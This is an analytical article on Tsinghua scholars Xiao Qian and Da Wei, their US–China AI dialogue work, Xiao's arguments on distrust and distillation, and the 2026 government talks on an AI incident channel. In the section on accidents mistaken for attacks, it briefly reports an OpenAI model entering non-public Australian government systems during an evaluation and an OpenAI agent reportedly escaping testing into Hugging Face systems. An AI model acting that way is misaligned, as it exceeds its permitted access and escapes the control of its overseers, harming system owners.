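# Xiao Qian and Da Wei of Tsinghua University on AI governance and US–China rivalry

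## Who are Xiao Qian and Da Wei, and in what capacity do they speak?

Da Wei (达巍) is the director of the Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), a research centre at Tsinghua University in Beijing, and Xiao Qian (肖茜) is a deputy director. Xiao works mainly on AI governance, the rules and understandings through which governments try to limit the harm AI could do. She argues that China and the United States can reduce the dangers they share while still competing. Da studies US–China relations as a whole and treats AI as one part of them. Neither holds a government post today, though both spent much of their earlier careers working in or for the Chinese state.

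### Two careers

Xiao began as a diplomat. According to Tsinghua CISS, she worked from 2003 to 2014 in the foreign ministry and the Chinese embassies in Russia and the UK, rising from Third Secretary to First Secretary, a middle rank well below ambassador. In 2015 she joined the staff of the Foreign Affairs Committee of the National People's Congress, China's legislature. According to Tsinghua's Institute for AI International Governance (I-AIIG), from the same year she also helped set up and run a strategy institute at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, where she organised several meetings between Chinese and American experts. She came to Tsinghua in January 2019 and helped found both CISS and I-AIIG. Neither institution lists any technical training for her, and her authority on AI comes from diplomacy and the talks she has organised.

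Xiao Qian of Tsinghua was never an ambassador, though some readers take her for one. China's ambassador to Australia was a different Xiao Qian, a man whose given name is written with another character (肖千) but looks the same in the Latin alphabet. Fu Ying, the founding chair of CISS, may add to the confusion because she did serve as ambassador to Australia, the UK and the Philippines. The author's note to Fu's *Intelligence, Humanity, and Major-Power Responsibility* also lists her as a former vice foreign minister and a former head of the legislature's Foreign Affairs Committee, for which Xiao worked.

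According to Tsinghua CISS, Da spent more than two decades at the China Institutes of Contemporary International Relations (CICIR), a state think tank in Beijing, and directed its Institute of American Studies from 2013 to 2017. He was then assistant president of the University of International Relations before moving to Tsinghua in January 2021. He knows Washington first-hand from his time as a visiting scholar at the Atlantic Council and Johns Hopkins University in the 2000s, and he spent part of 2024 at Stanford. The Bush China Foundation, an American body that promotes US–China ties, credits him with "hundreds of policy papers for the Chinese government". Officials have evidently long been among his readers, but that figure doesn't show what he advised or whether anyone acted on it.

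### The talks between CISS and Brookings

Much of Xiao's standing on AI rests on a Track II dialogue, the diplomats' term for unofficial talks between experts from different countries (talks between governments are Track I). CISS runs it with the Brookings Institution, a think tank in Washington. Xiao described its origin in a webinar of January 2025, Brookings' *How will artificial intelligence impact security relations* (2025). In July 2019 CISS held a session on AI at a peace forum. Brookings then approached a former Chinese vice foreign minister, by Xiao's description Fu, and asked whether the two institutions could hold talks on AI and national security. The first round took place that October. By June 2026 there had been 14, by the count of Xiao, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.*

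The teams meet in neutral countries with funding from two private bodies, the Berggruen Institute and the Minderoo Foundation, according to Brookings' *Laying the groundwork for US-China AI dialogue*. Colin Kahl, who ran policy at the Pentagon for part of the Biden administration, has led the American side. Tsinghua CISS's *The China-U.S. Track II Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence and International Security* (2024) lists Xiao first on the Chinese team, followed by two retired senior colonels who used to work at China's National Defense University and a director from CICIR. It adds that a few important members prefer to stay anonymous. Da is not among those named.

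Each side began by writing memos on how it thought AI systems could fail. Chris Meserole, who helped launch the dialogue at Brookings, said at the webinar that they did this because a government that believes its rival doesn't see the dangers has a reason to cut corners on safety itself. Jacquelyn Schneider of the Hoover Institution, a research centre at Stanford, later wrote scenarios in which an AI-enabled weapon causes an accident, deliberately leaving unclear whether the weapon was Chinese or American. At in-person meetings, the organisers mixed the two delegations so that Chinese and American experts had to work out together how an accident might escalate.

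The most tangible product is a pair of glossaries of AI terms, in which the American and Chinese teams each define the terms in their own way. Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* (2024) first appeared on 30 August 2024, and the American team has added to it twice since. The Americans often take their definitions from US government documents, but they state that none of the definitions is official. The Chinese definitions are in Tsinghua CISS's *Interim Findings on Artificial Intelligence Terms* (2024).

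The term "autonomous weapon" shows why a shared glossary is useful. The American glossary follows the Pentagon, which defines an autonomous weapon as one that can select and engage targets without further human intervention, even if an operator can still override it. Breaking Defense's *Biden launches AI ‘risk and safety’ talks with China* (2023) explained that Beijing tends to count only weapons that have no human oversight and that nobody can switch off. Two delegations could therefore both support a ban on "autonomous weapons" but mean quite different weapons. Xiao took encouragement from the joint glossary of nuclear terms that the five permanent members of the UN Security Council published in 2022, after ten years of difficult discussion.

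R. David Edelman of the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, an American participant in the dialogue, shared a stage with Xiao in June 2026 at a United Nations conference on AI and security in Geneva. In a podcast recorded there, Brookings' *From Geneva* (2026), he said that the dialogue depends on mutual interest because there is no mutual trust. In his account, the two governments distrust each other on AI and many other matters, and their political relationship weighs on the experts whatever they do among themselves. Xiao had made a similar complaint at the webinar, saying that the talks became harder to hold as more sanctions came out. She still thought that the dialogue had met its original aims, though she described the achievement as understanding and trust "among our experts", a much narrower claim than trust between governments.

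### The Geneva talks and the nuclear statement

The governments took up the subject four years after the experts did. In November 2023 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed at Woodside, California, to open official talks on AI. Their delegations met in Geneva in May 2024 for the first session of the intergovernmental AI dialogue, which then lapsed until September 2026. The Japan Times (2024) reported that about nine officials from each side talked for seven hours, and that they discussed fears including a nuclear war set off by a computer.

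The meeting went badly. Four people who attended told the Los Angeles Times, in *Fears of an AI breakthrough force the U.S. and China to talk* (2026), that the Chinese officials dismissed American worries about runaway AI as academic and quickly turned to export controls, the American limits on selling advanced chips to China. In *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks*, MacCarthy and Schonander (2026) blame a mismatch between the delegations, since Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent political and foreign-policy officials. Ryan Hass, who directs the China centre at Brookings, called the meeting "shambolic" in his podcast with Edelman. Jake Sullivan, Biden's national security adviser, concedes in *China and America must get serious about AI Risk* (2026) that the session produced no significant results but says the two sides identified areas of risk that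 needed more work.

Six months later, on 16 November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi agreed in Lima that human beings, not AI, should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. China had never said so before, according to NHPR's *Biden and Xi take a first step to limit AI* (2024).

The experts reached agreement before the presidents did. In its commentary on the dialogue, written a few weeks before the Geneva session, Brookings reported that both teams already agreed on human control over the final decision to use nuclear weapons. Kahl told the webinar audience that the participants were proud to see the presidents endorse the principle, but he did not say that the dialogue had brought this about. Andrew Forrest, the founder of Minderoo, attributed the presidents' agreement to the publication of the glossary.

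There is some reason to think the experts' agreement is linked to the presidents'. It came at least seven months earlier, and people on both teams had careers that give access to officials. A former American official in a separate Track II series told DefenseScoop (*Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI*, 2024) that retired officials visit their old colleagues and "debrief over a beer", and that they hope the Chinese participants do the same at home. His team also met Pentagon staff before its session in Thailand and planned to see them again afterwards.

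But the White House wanted this pledge anyway. The United States had already made the same commitment with Britain and France, and before the Woodside summit the China scholar Bonnie Glaser told Breaking Defense that the administration was interested in engaging Beijing on it. Sullivan writes that the joint statement took more than a year of negotiation. He calls Track II talks valuable but no substitute for talks between governments, and he does not credit them with the result. Sun Chenghao, a CISS fellow on the Chinese team, attributes the consensus to the two presidents in his essay for the volume by Xiao and colleagues, and describes Track II as a supplementary channel. CISS's interim report of April 2024 does not include the nuclear principle among the dialogue's achievements to that point.

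Forrest's version is the hardest to believe. The glossary came out eleven weeks before Lima, when the governments had already been negotiating for months, and its American half has an entry for "meaningful human control" but none for nuclear launch. Other unofficial talks can also claim some credit. A participant in the Thailand meeting told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have reached the agenda at Woodside without Track II dialogues, and he was not referring only to the one that CISS and Brookings run.

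MacCarthy and Schonander point out that the Lima declaration was not a formal agreement. They argue that each government already thought it wise to keep humans in charge of nuclear weapons and would have done so whatever the other did, so the diplomats had only the timing and the setting to negotiate. If they are right, nobody needed to persuade Beijing of the principle, and the experts could at most have helped persuade it to state the principle jointly with Washington. Sullivan thinks that step was difficult for Beijing, because Russia had opposed similar language and a bilateral statement would open a gap between Moscow and Beijing. That autumn, China had declined to sign a declaration on military AI at a conference in Seoul. When a reporter asked about this on the day of the Lima statement, in the White House's *On the record press gaggle by APNSA Jake Sullivan* (2024), Sullivan replied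 that he could not speak to Chinese decision-making.

So the dialogue showed in advance that well-connected Chinese experts could accept the sentence. Whether it helped change their government's position remains unproven, and settling that would require an account from the Chinese side of what changed between Seoul and Lima.

### How far they speak for Beijing

Formally, Xiao and Da do not speak for the Chinese government. Schneider told the Brookings audience that nobody in the dialogue could speak for either side's military. Lu Chuanying, a member of the Chinese team, stressed that he was giving a personal view, then said he doubted that current methods would lead to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that equals or surpasses human abilities across the board. Xiao then said that Chinese experts argue fiercely over whether such AI is near. On this technical question, at least, the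 Chinese participants were not repeating a single agreed position.

Xiao stays much closer to the official Chinese position when she writes about the conduct of the two governments. In her 2026 essay she writes that China has repeatedly shown its openness to dialogue on AI safety. She asks Washington to change its mindset but makes no matching request of Beijing. Her arguments may still be right, but this makes her published work a poor place to look for disagreements inside the Chinese government.

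The events of 2024 are a rough test of how well the CISS experts' views predict official behaviour. Anyone who took the agreement on nuclear launch that Brookings reported that spring as China's position would have been wrong about what China did in Seoul but right about Lima. The experts' work was a worse guide on runaway AI. The Chinese team had exchanged papers with the Americans for years on how AI systems fail, yet Chinese officials in Geneva dismissed such worries. Sullivan told The Times that Xi Jinping and his foreign minister seemed convinced that some cooperation was needed but felt far less urgency about it than the Americans. What Xiao and her colleagues say is therefore better evidence of which ideas are acceptable in Beijing's policy circles than of what the government will sign, or when.

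Da wrote for officials for years, which suggests that he knows what they worry about. He studies American policy, a subject on which Beijing can obviously use advice. But he wrote his published essays for the public, and outsiders cannot compare them with the papers he wrote for the government.

Edelman counts deniability among the merits of Track II, because experts can explore an idea while their governments remain free to adopt or drop it. That deniability also makes the experts' proposals harder for foreign readers to interpret. When Xiao proposes a new channel or a joint safety test, outsiders cannot tell whether she is floating something officials have already discussed or only offering an idea of her own.

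## Why does Xiao Qian think distrust blocks cooperation on AI?

Xiao believes that officials in Beijing and Washington recognise many of the same dangers in AI but do little about them together, because neither government trusts the other to show restraint. Xiao (2026) writes in *Inflection Point in an Era of Distrust* that each government judges any joint proposal first by whether it would help the other.

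However, distrust was only part of the problem at the 2024 Geneva talks. In *Can U.S. and China Rebuild Trust on AI?*, Xiao (2025) acknowledges a mismatch between the two delegations' priorities, which greater trust alone would not have removed.

### The security dilemma

Xiao explained her view most fully in November 2025, in a written exchange among members of the CISS–Brookings dialogue. Melanie Sisson, on the American side, had suggested ways to decide which military AI risks the two countries should tackle first. In *Steps toward AI governance in the military domain*, Xiao (2025) replied that the two countries would have to escape a "security dilemma" before they could make progress. The American political scientist John Herz proposed the idea in 1950. In a security dilemma, a state takes steps for its own safety, other states feel less safe and respond in kind, and all of them end up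 less secure even if none wanted a conflict.

She divides the idea into four parts and looks for each in the AI rivalry. First, no authority stands above the two states, since no binding global treaty covers AI. Second, each state is unsure what the other intends. Americans saw Chinese industrial programmes such as Made in China 2025 as a challenge to their leadership, and Chinese officials see American export controls as an attempt to hold China back. Third, governments in general are putting security ahead of openness. Fourth, she says the rivalry has made nobody safer.

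The evidence for that last step is thin. Xiao cites an American survey on defence and the Munich Security Report 2025, both of which found widespread feelings of insecurity, but people had many reasons to feel insecure in 2025 besides competition over AI. Her account is also lopsided, because the security measures she names are all American. They include investment screening, export controls and the Entity List, a blacklist of foreign organisations that need a licence to receive American technology. China appears mainly as a country whose growth alarmed others, but in a security dilemma both sides take precautions.

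Ten months later, Xiao (2026) gave a better example in *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust*. She notes that Washington restricted imports of advanced Chinese humanoid robots and connected power inverters on cybersecurity grounds. Meanwhile, China's national vulnerability database reported what it called a backdoor in Claude, the AI model made by the American company Anthropic, and Alibaba banned the use of Claude within the company. Each side could defend its action as a precaution, but the action gave the other side a new reason for suspicion.

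In her March 2026 essay, Xiao adds that AI itself deepens distrust because the systems are complex, opaque and quick to change, which makes it hard for a government to verify what its rival intends to do with them. In *Beyond the AI Race*, published that May, she describes the crisis she fears, in which a system malfunctions, the other government mistakes the failure for an attack, and the speed of automated systems leaves little time to find out what happened.

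Colin Kahl, who leads the American team, attributes more of the problem to the technology. In his reply to Sisson, he points out that software with military uses can sit on civilian networks, and that an observer can hardly tell whether a drone or satellite runs AI at all. Inspections thorough enough to find out might expose weaknesses or help spies. If Kahl is right, warmer relations would not make an agreement on military AI much easier to check. When governments cannot verify a promise, they have to rely more on trust, and trusting is also riskier.

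Xiao incorrectly reports Sisson as saying that there is no method for ranking the risks. Sisson wrote that there are "many alternative methods" and described three, all of them imperfect. Sisson did say that nobody has an accepted way to estimate how likely an AI-powered military crisis is, but that is a gap in knowledge that would be a problem for close allies too.

### Does trust have to come first?

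In April 2025 Xiao compared English and Chinese dictionary definitions of trust and reduced them to credibility, predictability and reliability. She wrote that rebuilding a basic level of trust was "the only way out". In November she called it "the only viable path forward" and wrote that any confidence-building measure on AI, meaning a limited step such as a notification or a contact point, required efforts to get beyond the security dilemma. It is odd to put those efforts first, because governments adopt such measures when they don't trust each other, as they did with Xiao's own examples in *Beyond the AI Race*, the hotlines and arms control agreements of the Cold War.

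By March 2026 Xiao had changed her mind, or at least her emphasis. She called "strategic mutual trust" on AI unrealistic and proposed narrow technical cooperation "not to establish trust, but to reduce the probability of miscalculation". In May she again hoped that small steps would rebuild a minimal level of trust. In September she wrote that meaningful progress in official talks would probably depend on "a minimum level of mutual confidence".

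Some of this difference is in the wording. "Basic" trust is less demanding than "strategic" trust, so Xiao can consistently ask for the former while giving up on the latter. Her practical advice also stayed much the same. In April 2025 she already wanted the two governments to set aside the most sensitive subjects, talk about the others "and then gradually build trust". But the essays still differ on whether cooperation requires trust. In the November 2025 essay, the two countries cannot make progress without it, while in the essay from four months later they can cooperate without even trying to build it.

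Her September essay comes closest to reconciling the two positions, because she spells out what the minimum would involve: no new sanctions or technology restrictions just before a meeting, less talk of rivalry, and room for technical experts to keep working. These steps amount to predictability, one of the three elements in her definition, and a government could offer them to a rival it thoroughly distrusts. Washington would bear most of the burden, though, since the sanctions and restrictions she describes are largely American.

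In her March essay, Xiao offers a cultural explanation for the deadlock. She writes that Western governments expect trust to grow gradually out of rules, mechanisms and transparency, while Chinese diplomacy more often treats trust as a precondition. Formal cooperation on sensitive technology with a distrusted partner therefore doesn't seem worth the risk to Beijing. If she is right, Washington is proposing trust-building mechanisms that Beijing won't accept until trust exists.

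She cites no documents or cases for this contrast. Sun Chenghao, her colleague at CISS, partly agrees. In the exchange with Sisson, he writes that technical schemes cannot ensure stability without political trust, though he also expects unofficial talks to build consensus gradually. One counterexample is the nuclear statement of November 2024, which Beijing agreed to even though the Biden administration was tightening its AI export controls that year, as Xiao herself complained. However, the statement did not require China to open anything to inspection, so her generalisation may hold better for agreements that would require it to report accidents or reveal how its systems work.

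Xiao then argues that AI should change the traditional Chinese view. A system that escapes control can do damage across borders, so the two countries need a shared understanding of the risks even if they never trust each other. This is an argument against a habit she attributes to Chinese diplomacy, though she doesn't present it as criticism of Beijing.

### The "tech right" and the AI Action Plan

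Two months before she applied the security dilemma to AI, Xiao had explained American policy differently. *Behind America's New AI Policy* (Xiao, 2025) reviewed the AI Action Plan that the White House published in July 2025. The plan called for lighter regulation, faster construction of data centres and power supplies, more domestic chipmaking, and wider use of AI in industry and the armed forces. She saw in it the ideas of the "tech right", a movement of conservative Silicon Valley entrepreneurs and investors who favour free markets and oppose what they call woke culture. David Sacks, a venture capitalist who became the White House lead on AI, played a central part in drafting the plan.

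The essay contains several factual mistakes. Xiao describes Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, as the CEO of Scale AI, which supplies training data. He had been a managing director there, and the CEO at the time was Alexandr Wang. She also writes that Trump "reissued" Executive Order 14179 in January 2025, although that was when he first signed it. A more important mistake for her argument is that she presents the data-centre project Stargate as a national initiative. It is a private venture that Trump announced at the White House, and calling it national makes American policy look more centrally planned than it was.

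The tech-right reading explains deregulation well but export controls poorly, because investors who believe in free markets have little ideological reason to forbid sales to China. In January 2026 the administration loosened one of those controls, replacing a presumption that it would refuse licences for Nvidia's H200 chips with case-by-case review, according to the House Select Committee on China's *Buy What It Can, Steal What It Must* (2026). The committee wants Congress to tighten the rules again, but Xiao tends to write as if "Washington" held a single view on export controls.

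Her two explanations also have different consequences for Beijing. If American policy comes from fear, as in a security dilemma, China could ease that fear and change the policy by making its own intentions clearer. It could do much less about a policy that came from the beliefs of Silicon Valley investors. Both explanations may be partly right, but Xiao does not say how much each contributes.

### The distillation dispute

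Distillation means training a model on another model's outputs to approach the other's performance at lower cost. In its April 2026 report, the House committee accused Chinese firms of doing this to American models through "industrial-scale fraud". Xiao replied within a week in the *South China Morning Post*. In *US-China AI race must strike a balance between security and openness*, Xiao (2026) treats the dispute as securitisation, in which a government turns an economic or technical matter into a question of national security.

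Xiao argues that a widely used technique of uncertain legal status came to be treated as a security threat because China was catching up. She cites a Stanford report on the narrowing gap between the two countries' models and suggests that this gap made Washington anxious. In her account, the government then drew leading AI companies into its security policy, and OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have become gatekeepers who can shut out rivals in the name of security. She says this hurts developing countries, because many of them can get advanced AI only by joining an ecosystem that a few firms dominate, on those firms' terms.

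She introduces the committee's findings with the words "whether fully substantiated or not" and never examines them. That is a serious omission, since the Americans' main complaint concerns how Chinese labs obtained the outputs. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) reported more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts:

| Chinese lab | Exchanges with Claude, according to Anthropic |
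|---|---|
| MiniMax | over 13 million |
| Moonshot | over 3.4 million |
| DeepSeek | over 150,000 |

Anthropic traced the accounts through IP addresses and request data, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. When Anthropic released a new model, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. OpenAI made a similar complaint to the House committee that February. It said DeepSeek was using "new, obfuscated methods" to get round OpenAI's defences, according to the Taipei Times (2026).

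The House Select Committee on China also described a market of resellers who help Chinese users evade American restrictions. One reseller, CloseAI, advertises its service for model distillation, among other uses, and counts Tsinghua University, Xiao's employer, as a customer. The committee does not claim that Tsinghua distilled anything, and a university can have many reasons to buy access to a model.

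The companies have a commercial interest in the matter, and only they hold the records behind most of this evidence. In September 2026 the US National Security Agency and two other agencies accused six Chinese firms of large-scale distillation. China's Commerce Ministry called the accusation groundless and said that American firms distil models too, according to *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures* (Chen and Li, 2026), an article in the state-run *Global Times*. The ministry's second claim is true, but it doesn't answer the charge of using fake accounts.

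Some American sources support parts of Xiao's case. Anthropic calls distillation a legitimate method, and the committee admits that existing law does not clearly cover all the conduct the committee calls stealing. In *How to Stop China from Freeriding on American AI*, Fedasiuk (2026) wants Washington to punish fraud but not restrict distillation itself. He thinks distillation explains less of China's progress than many in Washington believe, and predicts that blocking it would slow Chinese labs without stopping them.

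Early evidence fits his prediction. In November 2026, The Business Times reported in *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* that the Chinese company Z.AI had fallen behind schedule on its next flagship model, partly because American safeguards against distillation had improved. Z.AI still released a smaller model that month.

The security argument against distillation should worry Xiao, given her own priorities. Anthropic warns that a distilled model is unlikely to keep the safeguards that stop people from using the original to develop biological weapons or carry out cyberattacks. In a White House memo quoted by ASIS International, Kratsios went further, writing that distillation lets foreign actors deliberately remove such safeguards. Xiao mentions the fear of misuse but treats it as a sign of securitisation. Five months later, she named misuse by terrorists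 and criminals as the most promising subject for US–China cooperation. If distilled models do lose their safeguards, distillation makes that problem worse.

Her claim about developing countries is plausible, but she gives no figures and names no country. The most likely harm would be higher prices, because many users outside the two countries benefit from cheap Chinese models, and The Business Times reported that the American measures threaten the Chinese labs' cost advantage. So far those users have plenty of models to choose from. Chen and Li cite data from OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models, showing that Chinese models had been used more than American ones there for 19 weeks in a row. Zhou (2026) writes in *Washington Is Not Banning Chinese Open-Weight Models* that, by October, Washington had not put any Chinese model company on the Entity List over distillation.

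### Are both sides acting out of fear?

Xiao defines the security dilemma as one in which states "inadvertently" make each other less safe. Her diagnosis therefore depends on both governments mainly wanting to protect themselves, and many in Washington do not believe this of Beijing. Mahmood (2026), of the America First Policy Institute, told the House committee that China is an "adversary" that aims to overtake the United States in AI by 2030. Chan (2026), of Brookings, gave a milder account at the same hearing, saying that Chinese policymakers are not aiming for artificial general intelligence at all.

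The House committee says China wants control of its own AI technology to strengthen its military and keep future sources of power in the hands of the party-state, but also to withstand foreign pressure. That last motive is defensive, and American export controls give Beijing more reason for it, but they did not create it. The committee traces the drive for self-reliance to Made in China 2025, published in 2015, seven years before Washington began restricting AI chips. The controls may still have sped up that drive. The committee cites figures showing that the Chinese-made share of chipmaking equipment used in China rose from 25 per cent in 2024 to 35 per cent in 2025.

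Supporters of the controls regard them as defensive. They argue that China cannot yet make advanced AI chips in quantity, so denying it foreign ones limits what its armed forces and intelligence services can do with AI. Anthropic adds that a chip shortage limits distillation, which takes a lot of computing power at scale. Even so, Xiao has good grounds for writing in April 2026 that slowing competitors had become almost as important to Washington as staying ahead. The committee says broad controls can "frustrate" China's efforts to make key technologies itself, and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that "there is no day after tomorrow if China wins at this".

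But her diagnosis fits less well the stronger this evidence is. If Washington really means to hold China back, Beijing has not misread it, and better communication will not remove the conflict. This objection does not defeat Xiao's narrower argument from March 2026. Two governments that each want to come out ahead can still both want to avoid a war that starts with a software fault, and they need neither friendly intentions nor much trust to do so.

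In eight essays published between April 2025 and September 2026, Xiao directly criticizes Beijing only once. In the last essay, she faults it for calling for substantive technical talks without publishing a clear agenda or objectives of its own, which she says leaves the United States to set the terms. This is a criticism of Beijing's tactics that someone who agrees with its aims could easily make. She does not discuss the fraudulent accounts or how China's armed forces use AI in any of the essays.

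## What does Xiao Qian want the two governments to do, and what have they done?

Xiao published her most detailed proposals in *Foreign Policy* on 3 September 2026, less than three weeks before American and Chinese officials held their first formal talks on AI in more than two years. She wants the two governments to pick dangers that threaten both countries, set technical experts to work on them, and name officials who can call each other when something goes wrong. She does not ask for a treaty or for limits on how capable AI may become.

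She sorts the dangers into three categories taken from the International AI Safety Report, a survey of the evidence led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio. The categories are misuse by non-state actors, malfunctions of advanced systems, and systemic risks, meaning AI's wider effects on society.

### What she proposes

Xiao thinks the two governments have the best chance of early cooperation on preventing AI misuse, starting with cyberattacks and biological weapons. They could agree on categories of critical infrastructure to protect from AI-enabled attacks and draw up voluntary "negative lists" of cyber activities both consider unacceptable. She also wants them to make their watermarking tools compatible, so that each country can trace AI-generated content from the other, and to work together against deepfakes and fraud.

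The negative lists fit badly under this heading. Criminals and terrorists would ignore them, so the lists would mainly restrain the two governments' own hackers. Each government would have to give up operations it might want in a war, and it would have little way to check that the other had done the same. Cooperation against fraud looks much easier because it has already begun. Xiong (2026) reports in *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* that Xi said in November that joint work against online fraud had produced results.

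On malfunctions, Xiao wants the two countries to compare how they evaluate models, what testing they expect before release, and how they classify and report incidents. A joint technical group would meet regularly to do this. She says scientists also need places, online or in third countries, where they can disagree openly without worrying that taking part will make later travel harder or get their employers into trouble.

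She lists the protection of children, employment and education under systemic risks, and calls this perhaps the least politically sensitive category and the easiest place to show goodwill. She is probably right, but each country can write rules for children or retrain workers without the other's help. An agreement here would do little about the dangers that cross borders, which are her main reason for wanting talks.

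In 2025 Xiao called for security "red lines" and for AI governance led by the United Nations. The September essay mentions neither, though its negative lists are similar to red lines but less strict. Washington is more likely to accept a plan for two countries. EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026) reported that Trump told Asia-Pacific leaders in November that the United States opposed global AI rules. Beijing still wants the UN to have the central role, according to a foreign ministry statement in Xinhua's *米国とＡＩ政府間対話などで意思疎通維持へ 中国外交部* (2026).

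Xiao (2026) had already outlined much of the plan in *AI Safety Is Where U.S.-China Cooperation Still Matters*, an essay published during Trump's visit to Beijing that May. She asked for more expert dialogues, better communication about major AI incidents, joint discussion of safety testing, and confidence-building measures on military AI and cyber stability. The September essay adds the protected infrastructure, the negative lists, the technical group and the contact points. But it contains no specific measure on military AI, which is a strange omission given the crisis she describes.

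### When an accident looks like an attack

Xiao considers the matter urgent mainly because a government may mistake a technical failure for a hostile act. She describes the possible triggers only in general terms, as a false warning, a misclassification, or an unintended cyber action. OpenAI has disclosed a real incident that helps illustrate her argument. In June 2026, during an internal training and evaluation exercise, one of its models entered non-public parts of an Australian government service for Medicare statistics. According to EconoTimes' *U.S.-China AI Talks Are Due in November, but Alert Thresholds Remain Unclear* (2026), OpenAI found no evidence that the model had accessed individual patients' records.

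Suppose the model had entered a computer that helps run a Chinese power grid. Chinese defenders would see an intruder connecting from an American company's machines, and the traces might look just like reconnaissance for an attack. Beijing might demand an explanation, and officials in Washington could truthfully reply that they knew nothing about it, because the company had not yet noticed or had not told them. Chinese officials would have little reason to believe this. If they feared that the intruder was about to cut the power, they might break into an American network in return, and Washington would then face a deliberate attack.

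Retaliation is the weakest step in Xiao's argument. Governments tolerate a great deal of espionage without retaliating, and the Australian incident did not lead to retaliation. Xiao cites another case from 2026, in which an OpenAI agent reportedly escaped during testing into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. An open model from the Chinese company Z.AI helped contain it. The two incidents show that accidental intrusions happen, but neither created a crisis between states. Her argument is most persuasive where officials have only minutes to decide and a wrong guess could kill people, as with missile warnings or attacks on a power grid.

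Xiao proposes a modest remedy in which agencies in each country would designate emergency contact points. The agencies would use these to exchange messages about serious safety incidents, unexpected behaviour by frontier models, major cyber events, failures that affect critical infrastructure, and vulnerabilities in AI systems. In the power-grid example, an American official could call Beijing as soon as the company discovered the mistake, ideally before the Chinese defenders had drawn their own conclusions. The contact points could grow into a fuller crisis mechanism as the dialogue matures.

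Xiao acknowledges an "expertise-authority gap". Companies, universities and specialised safety groups hold most of the knowledge about frontier AI, while governments have the authority to manage a crisis. An official at a contact point may therefore have nothing useful to say until engineers at a private company explain what their model did. She recommends stronger government capacity and regular links between officials and experts, but does not say whether companies should have to report incidents or how quickly.

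A second difficulty, which she does not address, is that a government could launch a real attack and then use the contact point to call it an accident. Beijing would need evidence it could check, such as logs of the model's actions or proof that the company had shut the model down. Sharing this might expose trade secrets or security weaknesses, so the two governments would do better to decide in advance what they are willing to show.

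### What the governments did in 2026

The two governments began to act in May. After the Beijing summit, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the two countries would "set up a protocol" to keep powerful models away from non-state actors, and on 19 May China's foreign ministry confirmed that the presidents had agreed to an intergovernmental dialogue, as MacCarthy and Schonander recount. Bessent suggested that talks could start within four to eight weeks, according to aisafetychina's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*. In July, Beijing was still working out which ministries should send officials, according to Quartz (2026). The talks took about eighteen weeks to start.

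Bessent and Chinese vice-premier He Lifeng finally met on 20 September at JPMorgan Chase's headquarters in New York. Lim and Kok (2026) reported in *Despite trust deficit, US and China explore alert system for AI safety* that the two sides discussed a system for notifying each other of AI incidents that threaten national security. China's commerce ministry described the meeting as the first AI dialogue held within the two countries' trade consultations, according to Global Times' *China, US hold first dialogue on AI, to maintain close communication* (2026).

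Xi's state visit to Washington later that week produced the main agreement, which set up a regular dialogue and a communication channel for AI incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ slightly. The White House used the term "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI, and said the next exchange would take place "by November". The Chinese statement used "AI" and said "in November". The governments also agreed to sign a memorandum on crisis communications between their armed forces, according to ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026).

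People involved in the Chinese negotiations told Yuyuan Tantian (玉渊谭天), a social media account linked to China's state broadcaster, that time had been short in September and the details would have to wait for November. In the same article, *中美11月人工智能对话谈什么*, Yuyuan Tantian expected the November session to define a "major risk" and settle which incidents the two sides must report, how quickly, and what should happen if one failed to report. On 10 November, Bessent said that the two countries would share testing methods and create a direct alert channel, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026).

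By early December neither government had publicly reported a separate November round, and it probably did not take place. When Bloomberg asked for a date on 8 October, China's foreign ministry told the reporter to ask the department in charge, according to *中美人工智能对话机制首次会议将何时举行？* (Wallstreetcn, 华尔街见闻). On 17 November there was still no date. Trump and Xi did discuss AI when they met in Shenzhen on 19 November, and Washington may count that as the promised exchange. But the meeting lasted about an hour and also covered trade, Taiwan and Iran, according to *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026), so the presidents can hardly have worked out reporting deadlines.

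The Shenzhen meeting produced vague results. Trump told NBC that the two leaders favoured "at least minimum guardrails" but had not defined them (BigGo Finance, *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit*, 2026). The next day, Bessent said the leaders had agreed that neither country should launch a major military operation without human involvement (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). That would extend the 2024 statement on nuclear weapons to other kinds of force. China's state news agency reported that Xi called for AI to remain under human control, but its account mentioned no military pledge. On 28 November, Udinmwen noted that neither side had explained how the understanding would work (*Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026).

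| Xiao's proposal of September 2026 | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|
| Protected infrastructure and "negative lists" | No agreement announced |
| Shared testing methods | Bessent expected an exchange; no results published |
| Joint technical group | No agreement announced |
| Emergency contact points | Incident channel agreed; staffing and alert thresholds not public |
| Cooperation on children and jobs | No agreement announced |
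| No new restrictions just before a dialogue | Washington tightened chip rules three days before Shenzhen |

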